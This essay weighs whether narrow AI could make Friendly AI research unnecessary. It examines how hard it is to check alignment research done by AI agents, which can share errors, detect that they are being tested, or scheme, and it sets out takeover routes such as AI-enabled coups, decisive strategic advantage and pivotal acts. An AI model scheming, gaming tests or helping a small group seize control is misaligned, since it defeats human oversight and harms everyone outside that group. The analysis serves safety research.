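Anyone arguing against automation therefore has to compare AI research with human research, and Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse.

The first difficulty in checking alignment research done by AI is optimisation pressure. Training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could then see from the name that it was being tested. Copies of one model share their training and so may share their errors. Agents can produce so much research that people review it hastily and lose track of how the results depend on one another. Finally, a method for aligning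 a very advanced AI might rest on an argument that no human can follow.

Several recent studies address how well reviewers catch errors, although none is specifically about alignment research. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little.

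AI reviewers can do better on this kind of test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that raised hundreds of baseless objections could have scored well. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are also the kind of fault to worry about in a safety assessment, which may be wrong because nobody ran the experiment that would have revealed the danger.

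Reviewers do much worse when they see only the finished paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer reading a manuscript cannot tell whether the results were invented. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out research projects from hypothesis to paper. They looked for four faults, including unsuitable benchmarks and selecting the best results afterwards, and found several of them. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), the team's audits were right 53.7 percent of the time with the manuscript alone, where guessing would score about 50, and 81.5 percent of the time with records of the work as well.

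This is partly encouraging, because AI agents can keep complete records much more easily than people can. But the records mainly help auditors find faults they know to look for. They would show that every agent had made the same assumption, but not whether the assumption was true.

### Ten tests that may count as one

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how language models take on personas. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may be unreliable.

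Suppose that a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe before any testing, and that it then passes ten tests. A safe system passes each test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 50 percent of the time, so each pass is 1.8 times as likely if the system is safe.

If the tests are independent, ten passes multiply the odds of safety by 1.8 ten times, giving odds of about 357 to 1 and a remaining risk of about 0.3 percent. If all ten tests depend entirely on one shared assumption, they count as a single test, so the odds are only 1.8 to 1 and the risk is about 36 percent.

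People may not know which case they are in. The table also shows the result if they think the tests are probably independent but allow some chance that all ten amount to a single test.

| Chance that the ten tests amount to one | Remaining risk after ten passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 11% |
| Certain | 36% |

An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the tests are independent should therefore put the risk at 11 percent. Most of that risk comes from the 10 percent chance that they are not independent, in which case the ten tests amount to one. An unsafe system would pass one test half the time, but it would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, so it would be better to spend the time finding out whether the shared assumption holds.

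There is some evidence of how far AI judgements overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

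where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten judges were worth about 3.5. Using judges from different model families or giving them different prompts did not remove the shared errors.

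If the errors of ten safety tests were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the tests would count as about 2.2 independent tests, and the risk in the example would be roughly 21 percent. This is only a rough guide, because judging sentences is very different from testing for scheming. Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which supports the claim that AI errors are more correlated than human ones.

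These results are compatible with Litvak's, where adding more AI systems helped a great deal, because Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system caught it, while Kohli counted votes. Many similar reviewers can therefore be quite useful for finding possible faults, but their agreement that a paper has none is weak evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to select a few key papers, so that people have fewer overlaps to trace. But people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. The overlaps can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every result based on the assumption that it couldn't do so becomes doubtful.

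### Carlsmith's case for cautious optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith argues that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. For this target, people only need to check work of a quality that the best human experts can produce, rather than the work of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), as people often imagine.

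He also argues that this AI can be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence would itself count as one. So if people could have solved the whole problem alone, they could also build the automated researcher and let it help with the rest. They could stay involved after building it, and its safety might still depend partly on their supervision.

Carlsmith distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. A reader can check a physics textbook by working through its claims or by looking into who wrote and reviewed it. Most real checking combines the two. For example, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little, because a superintelligence could have invented it.

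One way to check the outputs of research done by AI is scalable oversight, such as having two AIs debate whether a paper is sound while a person judges the debate. Checking the process means studying how the AI behaves across many situations and what goes on inside it. If people could tell that the AI was honestly trying to do good research, they would have some reason to trust even the work they couldn't evaluate.

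Some kinds of alignment research are easier to check than others. For what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, people only have to see whether a measurement has improved. Most empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with further experiments. People have to check conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it, because they have no experiments or formal proofs to rely on when they need the answer. Carlsmith defines this last category by how people can check the work, so it excludes relativity, a great conceptual advance whose predictions physicists could test.

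People have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much weaker one of judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the AI and a method such as debate to arrive at the same results.
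- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find readers who miss them. Then see whether a checking method helps those readers.
- Train an AI on easy problems and see how well it does on harder ones that people can still mark. Use the result to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can mark.

The order is sensible, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments. They suggest using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, along with finished research projects that the AI has never seen. The two sides disagree more about how much success on these tasks would show about harder ones. An AI that does well on the second level of difficulty may fail on the third, where nobody can measure its performance because nobody can mark its work. People would have to predict that performance from a theory of how AI systems generalise, and the prediction would also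 be hard to check.

Carlsmith accepts some of this. He thinks a scheming AI could distort the evidence about how it generalises. He also thinks any safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that reaching his target won't require major conceptual advances that only argument can test.

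Much depends on whether he is right about that. If building the automated researcher takes only more and better experiments, people can check most of that work. If it takes a new understanding of what goals are or how minds generalise, people will need help with conceptual research before they have an AI they can trust to help.

### Whether objective benchmarks remove the problem

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that researchers can avoid the difficult judgements by choosing a benchmark in advance. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's agents repaired ten known faults in language models. They argue that such work is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks, rather than someone's open-ended judgement, determine whether a repair works.

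This is largely right about the narrow claim that a fix raised a score, especially on benchmarks the agents never saw. But people still had to choose the benchmarks, and the choice mattered because methods the agents developed against only one benchmark did not carry over to new tests.

The measures can also give conflicting results. In a further experiment, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The resulting methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In Petri's simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Somebody then has to judge, without a benchmark to settle it, whether the benchmarks or the conversations better predict how the model will behave when people use it.

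Some of the experiment's safeguards may also share weaknesses, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating. The rules it enforced were fairly concrete, such as a ban on using test data, and the hidden benchmarks provided a separate check. But if the model failed to recognize some way of breaking a rule, the agent and its reviewer might both have missed it.

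Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also note that agents have no target when a fault has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues therefore propose training a model on examples from earlier generations of models to predict which faults the next generation will have.

With benchmarks, people therefore use their judgement before the test, to decide what to measure, and after it, to decide what the score means. This still saves a lot of work, since nobody has to assess hundreds of methods by hand. But Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design the benchmarks too. If people overlooked a flaw in one of those benchmarks, it would affect all the research that relied on it.

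### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a stronger kind of check. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail that a program can verify every step. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it, so training an AI to please human reviewers gives it no advantage.

Translating a proof into Lean can expose errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and another AI system, Aristotle, translated into Lean. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only after this translation. When they translated the Lean version back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had already repaired the gap.

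But Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) calls a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one a "misformalization". The cause may be a mistranslation, missing detail, or an original statement that did not say what its writer meant. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes formalising part of statistical theory, calls a successful proof of a wrong statement the most dangerous failure. In that project, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review, and the agent kept rewriting its unfinished proofs of them until a person found counterexamples.

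Sometimes nobody is sure which statement should be proved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem whose published wording was vague. The proof settled one version of the problem, but mathematicians still had to work out whether Paul Erdős had meant that version.

This difficulty would be more serious for proofs about alignment. To prove that an AI will never seek power, somebody first has to define seeking power mathematically. A footnote to *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that no formal method can check whether a definition captures the intuitive idea. Still, a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. If researchers could state and prove more of their claims formally, reviewers could spend their time on the definitions and leave checking the proofs to the program.

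A correct proof can also teach people very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, but had learned very little from it. People can still use the theorem if they only need to know whether it is true, but to decide whether a theorem about an idealised AI applies to a real one, they need to understand which assumptions the proof depends on.

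Large volumes of AI-written research cause problems even in mathematics. OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on 6 October 2026, many with Lean versions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An AI released by mistake would be harder to withdraw than a mathematics paper.

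### What has to exist before the handover

Before people hand alignment research over to AI, they need methods for checking it that they have tested on problems with known answers. For assisted review, that means experiments like those Carlsmith proposes, in which people use the method to find planted errors they couldn't have found alone. These errors should include missing experiments and false assumptions shared by several papers, since current reviewers seem least likely to catch them.

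People also need a way to combine results that overlap. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing which evidence depends on which assumptions. They also propose testing whether agents can accurately predict sets of related events. Finally, they suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from the condensed version alone, and its success would show how much of the original the condensed version had kept.

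Some preparations are simpler. Companies can require agents to keep their code and full records, and give reviewers access to both. Companies can also decide before testing begins which results would stop a release. Somebody also has to know the subject well enough to say what a benchmark leaves out, which takes years to learn. Faster tools may not shorten that learning, which is a reason to start early even for somebody who accepts Karnofsky's rule about waiting.

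These needs support only part of SIAI's work in 2011. They are a stronger reason to study how to recognise a good answer than to try to write the answer out in full. The two are hard to separate in conceptual research, because people often learn what a good theory requires by trying to build one and seeing it fail. Separating them is even harder for questions about what is good, which have no agreed test.

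Karnofsky could reply that narrow AI will also help with the checking, and Litvak's results suggest that it already can. But people then need a reason to trust the AI that does the checking. They can test it with other AI systems, provided that those systems don't share its errors. To confirm that they don't, people need at least some answers they have verified themselves.

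## How AI could give a small team control, and what that would stop

The control route requires less human judgement than the research route, because a team that wants power doesn't have to decide whether a theory of Friendliness is sound. But the team has to get ahead of everybody else in some capability, then turn that lead into superweapons or control of the world's resources, and then stop rival AI projects before one of them builds an AGI.

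Karnofsky thought a very short lead might be enough. In an email of 26 May 2011, which he and Tallinn later published, he wrote that switching on a reporting AGI a day before anyone else would be a decisive advantage, because its owner could quickly develop superweapons. He agreed with Tallinn that groups with competing machines would try to sabotage one another, but he expected the first reckless and unethical owner to win. In June he described the lead as a week rather than a day.

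Both the day and the week refer to an AGI that reports its conclusions. Karnofsky thought a team with narrow AI might also become powerful enough to conquer the world, but he never said how long a lead it would need. The team would presumably need a longer lead, since people would have to do everything its tools couldn't.

### Tallinn's three questions

On 13 June Tallinn asked how much power teams with narrow AI could gain and whether they could block AGI, perhaps by setting up an all-controlling world government. He also asked whether it was worthwhile for people like SIAI's staff to think about this.

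Tallinn answered the first question cautiously. He thought narrow AI would become much more powerful as algorithms and hardware improved, but that its narrowness would leave the AI and its sponsors open to attack wherever the AI was incompetent. For example, a team might have an AI that designed weapons better than any human could, but be no better than anyone else at judging whom to trust. A rival could then bribe one of the team's engineers or persuade its guards to disobey. Tallinn also doubted that predicting a world full of intelligent agents was easier than programming, since he knew many people, himself included, who were good at programming and bad at prediction.

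Karnofsky replied that it might be impossible to predict people precisely at any level of intelligence, just as people can't predict exactly what an insect will do. That is a reasonable defence of his machine, since it might then predict people no worse than anything else could. But if he is right, a takeover would be riskier, because the team couldn't be sure how its opponents would respond.

On the second question, Tallinn gave narrow AI a "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" probability of preventing AGI. He answered yes to the third. Karnofsky agreed, but complained that SIAI seemed to take the answers to such questions for granted in pursuing its goal.

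Tallinn's estimate covers only the control route, while Karnofsky's "overwhelmingly likely" covered both. If the control route has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the research route would have to succeed in about 86 percent of the cases where nobody takes control for narrow AI to have a 90 percent chance of making SIAI's work moot. So anyone who accepts Tallinn's estimate can still agree with Karnofsky, but only by relying mainly on the research route.

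### A firm that improves its own tools

The economist Robin Hanson considered a similar plan in 2008, in blog posts that appear with Yudkowsky's replies in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a firm called UberTool that develops a set of tools that improve one another. The firm keeps the main improvements to itself, uses them to make still better tools, and comes into the open only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of doing this.

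Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 his laboratory demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. His team understood unusually early what computers could do, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation in *Friendly Teams* was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart's team much.

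Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit text, while the hard part of having ideas still happened in people's heads. His laboratory also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. If a firm produces 1 percent of the progress it uses and becomes 50 percent better at producing it, its overall progress rises by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thought this would change if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the outsiders' work.

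AI companies in 2026 are between these two cases. Their models do much of the programming and some of the research that goes into the next models, which Engelbart's software could not do. But most of the companies still depend on outside firms for chips and electricity, and those firms also supply their rivals.

Yudkowsky also doubted in 2008 that a week's lead would be enough. He imagined a hundred groups trying to build microscopic factories that could copy themselves, with one group succeeding a week before the rest. That group could soon have factories everywhere, but it would still need weapons or some way to govern, and designing those takes a lot of engineering. Without ready-made designs, he wrote, a week "might not be anywhere near enough".

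In another example, Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose minds run on computers at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about a year of thinking in 50 minutes, and about 190 years of thinking in a week. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much the leader can get done in it. His example also included machines that could build things very quickly, because thinking faster isn't enough if the team has to wait for tests and factories.

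*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) estimated that one of the great powers of the industrial era could have taken over the world if it had been 30 years ahead of the others. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it makes progress 100 times faster, about four months should be. For Karnofsky's week to be enough, progress would have to be about 1,600 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo also pointed out that no power ever got 30 years ahead, because there were always several leading nations keeping one another in check.

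### When a lead becomes decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The idea matters to governments as well as small teams. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who say the United States must develop powerful AI before China does are assuming that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

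In KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the book discussed how large the advantage would have to be. They started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano commented that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, about $10 trillion worth of work a year when the world total was roughly $80 trillion.

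Budgets have grown since then. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion that year. A team with that budget would have to become only about 45 times as productive to do $10 trillion worth of work. But the team would hardly be small, and governments would be watching it. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everybody else's.

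He thought a sudden change in what is economically valuable was a more realistic danger. If AI research went from a small part of the world economy to most of its value, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming. Another reader objected that a team wouldn't need most of the world's output, because being able to defeat the world's main armies might be enough.

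One reader gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a few hundred men overcoming millions. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were major reasons for the Spanish victories. Kokotajlo, joining the discussion years later, thought the allies made the comparison more relevant, because an AI might also gain power by advising one side in a human war. He was describing an AGI pursuing its own ends, but a team could use AI in the same way.

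The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a more direct test of whether a team with superweapons would stop its rivals. It lasted from July 1945 to August 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Readers disagreed about whether the United States could have won by attacking early. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, attributes America's restraint to human considerations that might not hold back a dominant AI system. The people on a team could have the same scruples, or be afraid of losing, even if their AI did not.

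A team would now have to disarm rivals that include states with large nuclear arsenals. The guests on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez argued that AI might make a first strike against such an arsenal more effective, but that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to achieve because nobody can test a strike on the real target. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of a state's 1,000 warheads, 50 would be left for retaliation. The guests thought a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons might be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation.

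### How long leads last in 2026

Artificial Analysis ranks AI models on an index that combines many tests. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released a week earlier, was ahead of both with 58. Scores on other tests have also jumped over similarly short periods. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well models learn to handle unfamiliar environments, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 30 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra six weeks later.

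Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were some way behind. Xiaomi said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the same index, about 7 points below the leaders at the start of the month and 12 below Opus 5.5. This gap shows that a team at a leading company has something the public can't download, but not how long an open model would take to catch up, because points don't translate directly into months.

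The rankings suggest that a lead in general ability is usually too short for a team that needs three years, though long enough for one that needs a week. But they cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best systems to itself could have a longer lead than they show. For example, the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October came from a model it had not released.

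A lead in one dangerous skill may matter more than first place on a general index. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only seven months earlier.

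This is much closer to Karnofsky's superweapon than anything that existed in 2011. A team with such a model might also skip the second step and attack rival AI projects directly, by stealing their models or corrupting their training, without first conquering anything. But the classification is OpenAI's own, and it describes what the model can do to computers. Victims can disconnect and repair their systems, and defenders can use similar AI to find flaws before attackers do. A state that feared a rival's lead could also sabotage the rival's training or bomb its data centres before the lead became decisive. Tallinn's point about weak spots also applies to today's general models, because the team still depends on buildings, power lines and staff.

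### Taking over a government

A team that could take over a powerful state from inside might not have to defeat it. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, considers how AI could make this easier. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group no longer needs their cooperation.

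The analysis describes three ways AI could give a small team control. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person. Someone could secretly build the same kind of loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

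Exclusive access is hard to avoid when a capability is dangerous. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. This keeps the abilities away from criminals but gives a few people a tool that nobody else has. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage.

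A coup makes the first two steps of the control route easier. The plotters need an advantage only over their own government, and if they succeed, they inherit its army and the country's lead in AI. But a coup doesn't complete the third step. Someone who took over the United States could shut down OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work, but would still have to deal with developers in China. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. One commenter on the analysis thought that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control.

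### Stopping rivals with one act

Stopping other people from building dangerous AI may require much less than ruling them. Yudkowsky later used the term "pivotal act" for a single large action, carried out with the help of a limited AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example was destroying all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He didn't recommend doing this, and offered it only to show how drastic a sufficient act would be.

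A pivotal act is an easier version of the control route, because the team doesn't have to run the world's economy or win a war against everyone. But its effect has to last. If the act destroyed chips that factories could replace in three years, its effect would last only three years unless the team also disabled the factories or monitored them, and decades of monitoring would begin to resemble government.

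In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had named a way for an AI weak enough to be safe to stop everyone else, and that he thought none existed. If he is right, narrow AI can't do what Karnofsky expected of it, and a team that attempts the control route needs an AI dangerous enough to require Friendly AI research, which the route was supposed to make unnecessary. Tallinn was more hopeful, estimating some chance that narrow AI would be enough.

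A country with a large lead in AI could also persuade others peacefully to give up their projects. Walker mentions a digital version of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the original plan while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, so a lead doesn't guarantee agreement. An agreement would also need inspectors, because a single hidden project could defeat its purpose.

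### Rivals' AI and the team's own

Stopping rivals could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose that twenty projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of building an AGI that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. If one team stops the other nineteen without changing its own plans, the chance falls to 5 percent. The team may also be able to reduce its own risk, since it no longer has to hurry.

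The remaining 5 percent comes from the team's own AI, which controlling other people does not make safe. The team can stop developing AI if it is sure that it has stopped every rival. But if it suspects that a few projects have escaped, it has a reason to keep improving its own AI to stay ahead of them, and this could put it under pressure to build the kind of machine it had stopped others from building.

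Gaining control also doesn't change the team's aims. A team can win because it has better weapons or fewer scruples, and neither is evidence that it wants something good for everyone else. Tallinn listed using a reporting AGI to take over as a risk to humanity's existence, alongside nanotechnology or biotechnology getting out of control. In Karnofsky's scenario, the likely winner was the first reckless and unethical person to switch on the machine.

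## Whether controlling the world settles what to do with it

A team with good intentions could win control of the world and still ruin it by mistake. The LessWrong commenter who objected to the control route in 2011 made this point in a sentence or two. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A team that controls the world can bring about many different outcomes, and nobody can stop it.
2. To use this power well, the team has to know which outcomes are good, state them to any powerful system that will carry them out, and notice an irreversible mistake before making it.
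3. Winning control doesn't give the team this knowledge or these abilities.
4. Much of Friendly AI research is an attempt to provide them.
5. So the team still needs the research that its victory was supposed to make moot.

The argument applies fully only if the team goes on to reshape the world with a powerful AI. A team that shuts down every AI project and otherwise leaves people alone doesn't have to describe a good future to a machine. Such a team needs the same political judgement as any government, though its mistakes may be harder to undo because no rival can correct them.

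The team might also learn something from winning control, since to get superweapons it must already have told an AI what it wanted and checked the result. But it can't check a plan for humanity's future the way it can check a weapon, by testing it on a small scale against a standard people agree on.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides Friendly AI research into three problems: keeping an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and finding a kind of goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky called avoiding extinction the hard part and warned against spending time on what the AI should do, which he compared to planning the victory party before the revolution. Yet he thought people could easily fail at that too, and wrote that most revolutions that succeed then fail at being nice. He gave no figures for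 this, but it is a fair warning that taking power and using it well require different skills.

The commenter also doubted that AI could give anybody much power, because a wish for power is as hard to state as any other. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a reader replied that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, had become powerful with the help of machines. The doubt also fits badly with the rest of the argument, since a team that can't gain control never has to decide what to do with it. Somebody also pointed out that an unethical ruler might wreck part of the world on the way to power; acting wisely afterwards would not help the people who died.

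### A wish to rescue somebody from a fire

The commenter's remark about wishes refers to a story from 2007. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined somebody in a wheelchair whose elderly mother can't get out of a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time again and again until it lets an outcome stand. If an outcome would normally have probability p, and the pump resets it with probability r, its final probability is proportional to

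p × (1 − r).

If the pump resets after 99 percent of heads and 1 percent of tails, a fair coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1.

The pump doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, far from the centre. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule prevents only one of the possible disasters.

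The pump also has an emergency button for regrets, meant to cover anything the user forgot to mention. It resets almost every future in which the user presses the button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button, and the pump lets that future stand because he never pressed the button. A team in control of the world could make the same mistake if it relied on complaints to learn that something had gone wrong, because it would hear none from people it had killed or frightened into silence.

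The user wants his mother to be alive, uninjured and not traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but might hesitate over the death of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

This overstates the danger of a weak pump. Suppose firefighters would normally save the mother 10 percent of the time, and the gas main would explode and throw her out once in a million times. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump lets the explosion stand more than 100,000 times as often as it lets the rescue stand. At milder settings, the user would usually see firefighters arrive. The danger comes from pushing very hard for the highest score, and a cautious team could ask for modest improvements of a familiar kind. That approach would not help the team choose a future for humanity, because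 no such future is familiar.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story because people had taken it as a claim that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He had meant that human values are complicated, and that an AI's goals have to include everything people value, however well it understands those values. Current language models interpret a request to rescue the mother as a request to save her life, so a team could state such a wish in a sentence. The team would still need research on how to make an AI act on what it understands, and would still have to know what to wish for.

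### Reading the plan before acting on it

Karnofsky already knew this argument when Tallinn sent him the story on 15 May 2011. He replied in their emails that it applied well to an AI that brings about outcomes, but that the AI he had in mind would only report a plan, which the user could inspect and change.

In the fire, such a machine might recommend blowing up the gas main. The user would not have thought to forbid this, but would reject it on sight. Having the user review the plan is a good answer to the problem of wishes, because people can recognise a terrible plan much more easily than they can list in advance everything that could make a plan terrible.

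However, a rescue takes minutes, and nearly everybody agrees on what counts as success. A plan for the world would affect billions of people for decades, and nobody could read all its predicted consequences. The user could ask to see only the worst ones, but would then have to tell the machine what makes a consequence bad, which is part of the original problem. A machine that understands people well could choose sensibly, but the user would then be relying on its judgement about what matters.

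Karnofsky also answered that a greedy user would ignore Friendliness research, while a well-meaning user who accepted "checks and balances" would be safe without it. If both claims are right, Friendliness research would help neither kind of user.

Checks and balances protect well against selfishness and against mistakes that other people can see, but much less against mistakes that everybody makes, such as overlooking the same consequence of a plan. They also require people with the power to block a decision. A president faces courts and voters that he didn't create and can't easily abolish, but a team that has conquered the world has no such opponents, so any checks on it last only as long as it chooses to respect them. Karnofsky's answer therefore works better for a company that owns a reporting AI under an ordinary government than for the victorious team of the control route.

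Besides the greedy user and the well-meaning one who accepts checks, there is the user who makes a mistake. On 15 May, Tallinn had suggested that somebody trying to take over the world with such a machine might accidentally destroy the world through a bug or an ambiguous question. Even a greedy user wants to avoid that, and so has a selfish reason to care about some safety research.

Karnofsky's account of the greedy user supports this. He wrote on 26 May that such a user would be especially unwilling to let an AGI modify itself and act in the world if the user knew SIAI's arguments about the danger. So Karnofsky expected the greedy user to reject SIAI's solution but perhaps to heed its warning.

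Tallinn agreed that Friendliness research would probably not help much once somebody was using a reporting AGI to take over. He thought it could help earlier, by making it more likely that somebody would build a Friendly AI first, and he expected SIAI's work to make developers more aware of safety. Research is therefore useful against a greedy user only if it makes a difference before the takeover. If the user is well-meaning, people need ways to make long plans readable and to find consequences nobody thought to ask about.

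### Using control to buy time

A defender of Karnofsky can accept nearly all of the commenter's argument and still think SIAI's early work was wasted. Once the team wins, it can stop every dangerous AI project, and then spend decades working out what a good future looks like and how to build a safe AGI, with better tools than anybody had in 2011. The control route removes the deadline, which gives the research route time to succeed.

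The combined plan is stronger than either route alone, but it works only under four conditions.

The team has to keep control. If it has a 1 percent chance of losing control each year, its chance of keeping it for a century is about 37 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the yearly risk must be about 0.1 percent. The leaders will also die or retire during that century, so their successors have to continue the plan. Even if the team lost control early, other people could use whatever research it had published.

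The team has to want to use the time for moral inquiry. Karnofsky expected a reckless and unethical winner, who would be unlikely to fund decades of such inquiry and then give up power because of its results. A narrow-AI team might be better, but we have no reason to expect that just because it gained control through narrow AI.

**The team must not do anything irreversible too early.** It may not know which decisions are irreversible. In an example Yudkowsky gave in 2004, the first powerful AI gives every individual what that individual would want on reflection. The programmers must decide who counts as an individual and how people's wishes may affect one another, and nobody can change those rules afterwards. If the AI instead begins with a collective decision, people can still switch to the individual arrangement later. A team that hands out power or property to reward its supporters may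 close off choices in the same way.

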